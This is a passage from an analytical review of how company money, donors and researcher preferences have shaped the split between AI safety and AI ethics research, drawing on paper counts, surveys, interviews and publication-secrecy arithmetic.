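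Hagendorff and Meding also found that companies were about two years ahead of universities on fashionable topics. That estimate comes from the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement", with similar patterns for "convolution" and "deep". "Adversarial" refers both to a popular way of generating images and to the study of inputs that fool a neural network, so the companies' lead on that word may reflect early work on safety or on image generation.

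### After the products arrived

The favourable results end in 2019, before companies were selling chatbots. The newest comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It divides credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions.

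Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the harms AI does once people are using it. They searched for papers on eight such subjects, which made up 4% of company research and 6% of academic research (their counts divided by each group's total). The comparison changes somewhat when the results are broken down.

| Subject | Share of academic papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
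| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy (such as made-up facts and coding errors) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Audits and disclosure, persuasion and flattery, advertising and hiring, and copyright | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the companies' shortfall is in medicine, misinformation and finance. They published twice the academic share on accuracy and about the same share on the other topics. Some of these differences may have causes other than companies avoiding awkward subjects. Several of the universities have hospitals, which makes medical research easier, and companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. Avoidance is a more plausible explanation for the shortfall on misinformation, since a company gains little by documenting how its own model helps people deceive others.

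The keywords are also loose. Any abstract with the word "financial" counts as research on a high-risk use, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability.

The 6% figure may be the most worrying, because it suggests that universities are not filling the gap. Strauss and colleagues blame a lack of data. Companies can see what users ask, how the model answers and what goes wrong, while outsiders have to rely on news reports and a few collections of conversations. No paper in Strauss and colleagues' sample, from either group, dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Companies also have a legal reason not to publish studies of harm, since these could help someone sue them.

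Outsiders do most of the published research on how companies handle AI ethics and safety internally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers on the subject. Academics took part in 87% of them and company researchers in about 20%. The number of papers rose from two in 2019 to 21 in the first eight months of 2025.

Safety and reliability research as a whole made up 16% of the companies' papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Part of this difference comes from labeling, since companies increasingly treat bias as a feature of a model's personality, to be corrected in training, and such work may count as alignment.

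These results help explain the older disagreement. Company researchers look neglectful when a study measures attention to ethics, and much less so when it measures attention to safety or combines the two. If that pattern is general, hiring by AI companies should increase safety research more than ethics research, even if no executive has a view on which matters more. The dates of the studies probably matter too, but studies from different years also used different measures, so it is unclear how much. Repeating Hagendorff and Meding's word search on papers from 2025 would help clarify this.

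### Do other researchers follow?

A narrow company agenda would do more damage if academics copied it. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tested this by following phrases from paper to paper. For each phrase they calculated

sticking factor = papers that use the phrase and cite an earlier paper containing it ÷ all papers that cite an earlier paper containing it.

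A phrase with a sticking factor of 0.3 is used by 30% of the papers that cite earlier work containing it. Sticking factors were calculated separately for phrases in papers by large technology companies, by academics, and by the two together.

The most contagious phrases came about equally from each of the groups, and the most cited papers were joint ones. Giziński and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say companies dominate AI research, and they think comparisons with tobacco encourage a selective view.

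This is good evidence against the claim that academics simply take their ideas from companies. It is less reassuring about neglected subjects, because a phrase can spread only after someone has written the first paper. If nobody publishes on chatbot addiction, the subject will not appear in the data.

### A comparison from social media research

None of these studies shows which kinds of ethics research attract company money. Social media research offers a useful comparison, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues broke down its company ties by topic. For each of 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, they checked whether any author had worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

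Nearly half of the papers (49%) had such a tie, but one was apparent to readers in only 20%. The top tenth of authors had 79% of the total years of company support, with each company's support for an author counted separately.

The papers fell into five groups. Company ties were about as common as average in papers on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. They were more common than average in research on misinformation sharing, much of which tests why people pass on false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, which studies how the network itself shapes what people see and do.

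One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users to research that blames the product. There were also nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, though the papers on sharing received only about half as many citations each. None of this would be visible from the 49% average alone.

But the breakdown doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may have picked researchers who already cared more about users than about platforms, and critics of the platforms may have refused company money or never been offered any. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether funding changed what researchers studied or went to researchers who already had those interests. The distinction matters less for the field as a whole, because funding only researchers who already ask questions convenient for companies also produces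 more research that suits them.

AI ethics could have a similar pattern. A company might be willing to pay for mathematical methods of protecting data or making predictions fairer, but not for research on who should be liable when its system does harm. The large share of privacy work among ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML would fit this pattern, though mathematical work suits those conferences whoever funds it. "The Grey Hoodie Project" puts everyone with an ethics paper into one group, so its data can't show whether the pattern exists. Someone could test for it by applying Bak-Coleman and colleagues' method, topic by topic, to the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro identified.

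### What companies choose to publish

All the evidence so far depends on papers that companies allowed the public to see. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) counted the research on three developers' websites and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The count covers 59 posts by OpenAI since 2016, 86 by Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers by Google DeepMind since 2023.

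The share of research about safety had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation mostly reflects its work around 2023.

The numbers are small, especially for OpenAI, which averages about six posts a year. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. The websites also serve different purposes. Google DeepMind's is an index of papers, while posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs are partly publicity.

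Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised more serious problems when Finke posted it on a discussion forum. One pointed out that the count had missed many alignment studies that Anthropic publishes only on a separate blog. This omission could explain some or all of Anthropic's decline, and Finke agreed to add the blog to a later version. Another noted that Google DeepMind does a lot of work in other sciences, which it can publish freely. That lowers its safety share compared with companies that work almost entirely on language models.

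The same reader thought the whole question unanswerable from public data, because companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. That objection is hard to get around. What outsiders see depends on two things:

published safety papers ÷ other published papers = (safety papers written ÷ other papers written) × (fraction of safety papers published ÷ fraction of other papers published).

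If a company publishes safety and other work at the same rate, the last bracket equals 1 and the public record is accurate. If it starts holding back capabilities work (research that makes models more powerful), the bracket grows and safety appears to make up a larger share of its research. A hypothetical laboratory that writes 100 papers a year shows how large the effect can be.

| | Safety papers written | Capabilities papers written | Capabilities papers published | Safety share of published papers |
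|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| Holds back three-quarters of its capabilities work | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Also halves its safety work and holds back nine-tenths of its capabilities work | 10 | 90 | 9 | 53% |

The last laboratory does half as much safety research as the first, but an outsider reading its website would think safety had become its main concern.

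Strauss and colleagues found that companies devote 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, against 12% at universities, but selective publication could explain the difference. If universities published everything, and companies published all their safety papers but held back 28% of the rest, safety and reliability would make up 12% of the research at both. Holding back that much is quite plausible. Strauss and colleagues found that public output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was delaying papers to protect its competitive position.

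When a company withholds capabilities research, safety makes up a larger share of what it publishes. Secrecy could therefore also account for some of the rise in OpenAI's safety share, but it cannot explain the fall in Anthropic's. Either safety became a smaller part of what Anthropic published, or the count was distorted because it left out the company's blog.

The conference counts are much less vulnerable to company secrecy. Suppose companies withheld 5,000 papers on other subjects from Silva and Oduro's ten venues in 2025. Publishing them would have lowered the safety share from 6.4% to 5.1%, which is still about ten times the share in 2020. Secrecy may have slightly exaggerated the growth of safety research, but it can't account for most of it.

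Companies also sometimes hold back work on ethics and safety, which reduces the attention these subjects get. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a 2020 Reuters investigation of internal documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams before writing on certain topics. Klinger and colleagues see Google's opposition to Timnit Gebru's paper that year as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of deep learning.

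Companies probably withhold research mainly for competitive reasons, since embarrassing findings are likely a small part of all safety research. If so, safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. This is a guess, because outsiders cannot see the unpublished papers. A company could show its actual shares, without revealing the papers' contents, by reporting how many its staff wrote each year on safety, ethics and capabilities, and how many of each it released.

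## What researchers and insiders report

Budgets and paper counts can't show why researchers chose their topics. Several teams have asked researchers questions, but mostly about what the field should study or what worries them about AI. The answers don't show what those researchers work on, since someone can want more safety research without doing any.

### Who sets the agenda

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of the respondents, 77% agreed with the statement "Private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field." Agreement was 82% in academia and 58% in industry.

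The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years. The organisers advertised partly on Twitter and through their own contacts, and Americans were 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association. The mix of employers matters less, since 70% would still have agreed if academia and industry had supplied equal numbers of respondents. But the organisers offered no neutral option and told people with even a slight leaning to pick a side, so the 77% includes some who agreed only slightly.

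A newer, larger survey found much the same for AI in general. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 of them. A majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

These answers show that many researchers believe company money steers the field, but not which topics gain or lose from it. For example, a linguist might resent companies for pushing researchers to study ever larger models and have no opinion about ethics or safety.

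### Seven in ten want more safety research

AI Impacts, a forecasting project that received one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues three times. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third survey, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They offered $50 for taking part and got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached. They asked 1,329 of them how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70% said more or much more.

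The question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Some respondents saw a version whose examples also included work on bias and fairness, and their answers were almost the same. The 70% therefore doesn't show that respondents favoured safety over ethics.

In the 2016 survey the figure was 47%. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% for a similar question, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", with a different definition of safety. Most of the rise in support seems to have come before ChatGPT, though the change in wording may account for some of it. Papers on safety in the narrow sense increased mostly after 2023, so researchers' support alone can't explain the increase. Other possible causes include money, jobs and better models to study.

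Support can also grow while the percentage stays flat. Someone who wanted "more" safety research in 2023 wanted more than the 2023 amount, which was already larger than the 2016 amount.

The low response rate is a problem for all these surveys. If a fraction r of the people invited respond, a share a of them agree with a statement, and a share b of the others would have agreed, then

true share = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

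About 15% of the researchers invited to the survey by Grace and colleagues responded, and 70% of those respondents wanted more safety research. Among everyone invited, that majority would disappear if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents agreed, which would make them much less keen on safety than the respondents. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent such a bias by keeping the invitation vague about the subject, and they found no sign of a large one when they checked. For the language researchers, the threshold is about 49%, so that result depends more on who chose to respond.

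Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system does what people ask for and not what they want. Most respondents called this a very important problem (41%) or one of the most important in the field (13%), and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But when asked how valuable it is to work on today, which is close to asking about their own choices, they didn't generally rate it above other problems. This is a good reason not to treat support for a topic as a sign that people will move to it.

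The survey's question about funding concerned progress in AI as a whole. Respondents estimated how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half the funding, and separately with half as much of each of four other inputs, such as researchers' effort. They thought all five had contributed substantially. So many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

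### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
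| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3.4% of people put existential risk first, and see this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative long-term risks. That figure understates interest in safety, though. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, loss of human agency and unspecified fears about safety brings the total to as much as 12%, and some of the malicious uses would count as well. Bias, privacy and inequality also add up to about 12%. By this measure, most AI researchers worry mainly about something outside the traditional core of either AI safety or AI ethics.

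The result is also more compatible with the AI Impacts survey than it first appears. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A person can believe that and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. AI Impacts also asked for the probability of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues let people raise the subject themselves.

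Who enters the field could affect which topics grow. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%). Researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who don't (5% against 1%). Where people work seems to matter less. People in companies worried somewhat more than academics about hype and jobs and almost never named the environment, but they were about as concerned about AI's effects on different groups.

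### What specialists want

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. About 58% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety named a lack of resources for AI ethics research as a concern (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer questions about, and the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are consistent with about 160 people having answered. A group of that size gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points, which does not account for people interested in ethics being more likely to answer.

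This is direct testimony that ethics researchers, or people who follow their work, see funding as a limit, though researchers in most fields would probably say they need more money. One respondent described a different limit, complaining that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and by how likely the work was to succeed. According to its abstract, the 53 respondents rated tests for dangerous capabilities and the oversight of AI agents among the most promising areas. Such capability tests were the main topic of only 11 papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Even allowing for work that appears in company reports, specialists' priorities are a poor guide to what conference authors write about. The survey also appeared under two titles, one about "safety and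 security" and the other about "reliability and security", which shows that research can be relabelled by changing one word.

Surveys of leading figures have a more basic problem, because someone has to decide who counts as one. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had chosen participants partly for sharing their views, and had given them memos arguing for particular priorities before polling them. The reader thought the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, in which case the results would mostly reflect whom the organisers had invited.

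None of the survey questions described so far is about why respondents chose their own topic. A survey on this would need to cover what they worked on before, what grants they applied for and whether they got them. It should also cover reasons unrelated to money. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid an important topic for fear that reviewers won't value it. Seeing a few of other people's papers on the topic accepted might remove that fear, but a grant would do little to help.

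### How the safety community recruited

Evidence on how people enter AI safety research comes from field studies. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how members of the AI safety community form shared values and decide what counts as knowledge. They analysed four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

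They illustrate the process with a hypothetical computer science student interested in the ethical consequences of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads forum papers on making the models safer.

Donors in this story pay for things like career advice, prizes and the organisations that employ the people writing on the forums, but no one offers the student a research grant. The essay *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety* adds that effective altruists give "community building grants" to recruit on major campuses and teach safety courses at universities like Stanford. This recruitment can influence people years before they write a paper.

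Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from some of academia's bad habits but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Working outside universities also lets donors act faster, because they can pay for a forum or a prize without waiting for a university to create a department.

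Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s, long before it had much money. They credit FTX's grants in 2022 with strengthening and expanding it, and note that it was still thriving after FTX collapsed. Their account fits a mixture of causes, in which a small group of committed people attracted donors, whose money then helped the group recruit many more. It is less useful for estimating how many safety researchers came in this way, because a study of forums and prizes would miss, for example, a student who wrote a paper about a jailbreak after reading about it in the news.

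### Ethics work inside companies

By contrast, people who work on AI ethics in companies say their main difficulty is keeping a share of the budget. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives and two worked on products. The companies included banks, a health-care firm and a social media company, and most were users of AI rather than leading developers. "Responsible AI" here mainly means fairness, bias and ethics.

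Companies were rarely against this work, but it tended to lose out to other goals. Asked what had made companies give it more priority, every interviewee named fear of bad publicity as a major motive. Several kept lists of other companies' failures to show their managers. Regulation and pressure from customers also helped. Earlier research by Ali and colleagues (2023), summarised by Wang, Datta and Dickerson, identified three obstacles: product launches take precedence, ethics is hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations break up teams, so what they have learned is lost.

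Eleven of the 16 interviewees said that generative AI had made people more aware of what such models can do and the harm they can cause. But one said that although more people now saw the importance of responsible AI, "it got less momentum than the business". In other words, ethics got more attention than before but a smaller share of the total. An outsider counting staff or projects in that company might have reported growth, even though the ethics team would have felt it was losing ground.

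One interviewee found it easy to get support for privacy assessments and bias tests, but harder to get it for work on accountability, transparency and the effects on workers. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer ethics problems with technical solutions, although a single interviewee is weak evidence.

One company was working on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to discuss the work in public or do anything visible. From public records, it would have appeared to be doing nothing.

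Heavy spending on AI by a few firms could make ethics more attractive to smaller companies. Training the best models had become so expensive that some of them could not compete on performance, and a reputation for responsibility gave them another way to stand out.

These interviews probably make companies look better than they are. The interviewers looked for cases where ethics had become a higher priority, and they recruited people through their own contacts, social media and referrals. People who had given up on the work and left the industry were less likely to take part.

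### The case that donors moved attention away from present harms

Some ethics researchers believe that rich donors shifted attention from the harms AI already does to catastrophes it might cause. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a well-known version of this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The title is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Silva and Oduro draw on that paper and on Ahmed and colleagues. Combined, the argument runs roughly as follows:

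1. A few very rich people believe that the arrival of superintelligent AI matters more than almost anything else.
2. Their money built a community that turned this belief into research, expert opinion and policy advice.
3. Companies and governments adopted the community's view of which risks are serious.
4. Talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to catastrophic risks is lost to present harms.

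The evidence about the donors is mixed. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names eight current or former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, and says they gave tens of billions of dollars to these movements. The 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety lists only $764 million in grants, so most of that money must have gone to something else, presumably companies that build AI. The eight also include Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who are much better known for investing in technology companies than for funding safety research.

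Gebru and Torres mainly criticise the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. According to Gebru's institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind it to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its supporters use the language of "safety" while building systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. Those origins, even if correctly traced, would not show whether safety grants drew researchers away from ethics work such as the study of bias.

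Ahmed and colleagues give good evidence that money helped build the community, and there is also good evidence that companies adopted its priorities. Leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro point out that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no equivalent trigger for discrimination. The exceptions they name are NVIDIA, which sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an ethics committee, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes. They argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests affect which research gets funded and published. The effect on research is plausible, but they don't measure it.

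Some prominent people have argued that the risk of extinction should take priority. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". An organisation whose leaders think this way will probably give more grant money to work on extinction risk than on problems such as biased hiring software.

The weakest claim is that AI safety has gained at the expense of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument" and decline to judge it. Money is limited, but each donor decides separately how to spend it. If Open Philanthropy had not funded safety, it would more likely have spent the money on another of its existing causes, such as global health, than on fairness in machine learning. The number of ethics papers has also kept growing.

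The argument works better for talent. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who is interested in the ethical consequences of AI, looks for like-minded people, and finds a safety group. If a well-funded ethics group had been recruiting on the same campus, the student might have joined that instead. AI ethics could lose many potential researchers this way while keeping its existing ones and publishing more papers.

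### Three replies

One reply is that better models, not donors, drew researchers to safety. The ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, explains that AI researchers had learned to avoid speculation after earlier hype ended in lost funding and ridicule. Philosophers such as Bostrom took over the subject. Then large language models turned some of the speculation into practical engineering. Five years earlier, according to the chapter, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with principles written in plain English.

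Russell has received large safety grants, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the account is convincing. A researcher could hardly study how to stop chatbots from deceiving people before there were chatbots capable of it. There was also some interest before ChatGPT was released. In the spring of 2022, a narrow majority of the language researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed thought that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for their field.

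This reply weakens the case against safety donors, but money could still have mattered, because investors and companies paid for the models. If the models drew people into safety research, general AI funding raised attention to safety indirectly, by producing systems that seemed worth worrying about and were easy to experiment on. It may have done less for ethics research on workplaces, courts and hospitals, where better chatbots don't help much.

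A second reply is that most of the growth came from outside the donor-backed groups, since about 85% of the additional safety papers at three leading conferences had no visible link to them. Critics can answer that donors don't need to pay for a paper if they have already influenced which problems seem important. That may be true, but it would fit almost any pattern of funding. To make the claim testable, critics could predict that authors without links to these groups mostly cite donor-backed work and borrow its terms. Researchers could check this by tracing phrases from paper to paper, as Giziński and colleagues did for company research.

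The third reply concerns public attention. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people different news headlines about AI in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The 2024 survey of AI researchers gives similar evidence, since misuse, misinformation and jobs still ranked well above extinction as concerns after more than a year of public debate about extinction.

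These results count against the idea that talk of extinction simply crowds other harms out of people's minds. They provide little evidence about grants or careers, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two problems, even if people can worry about both.

### How a choice was made, and how often

Testimony is the best evidence of how money influences a decision. The interviews showed that an ethics team can gain supporters while losing power, and that a company may hide good work for fear of criticism. Budgets and paper counts would have given no hint of either. One reliable account is also enough to refute a claim that something never happens.

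Interview evidence is much worse at showing how common these things are. All 16 company interviewees named bad publicity as a motive. If they had been a random sample, the true share among such staff would probably be at least 79%. But they were found through contacts and referrals, and no formula can estimate how far people found that way differ from the rest.

People may also misjudge their own motives. A researcher who moved into safety after winning a grant can honestly say that concern about AI was the reason, even though the grant gave them the time to read about it and become concerned. If asked what they would have done without the money, they would be guessing. Questions about facts they can remember and others can check, such as which grants they applied for and what they worked on the year before, are safer. If 400 randomly chosen people who have published safety papers answered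 such questions, their answers would give the share who had changed topic after applying for safety money to within about five percentage points.
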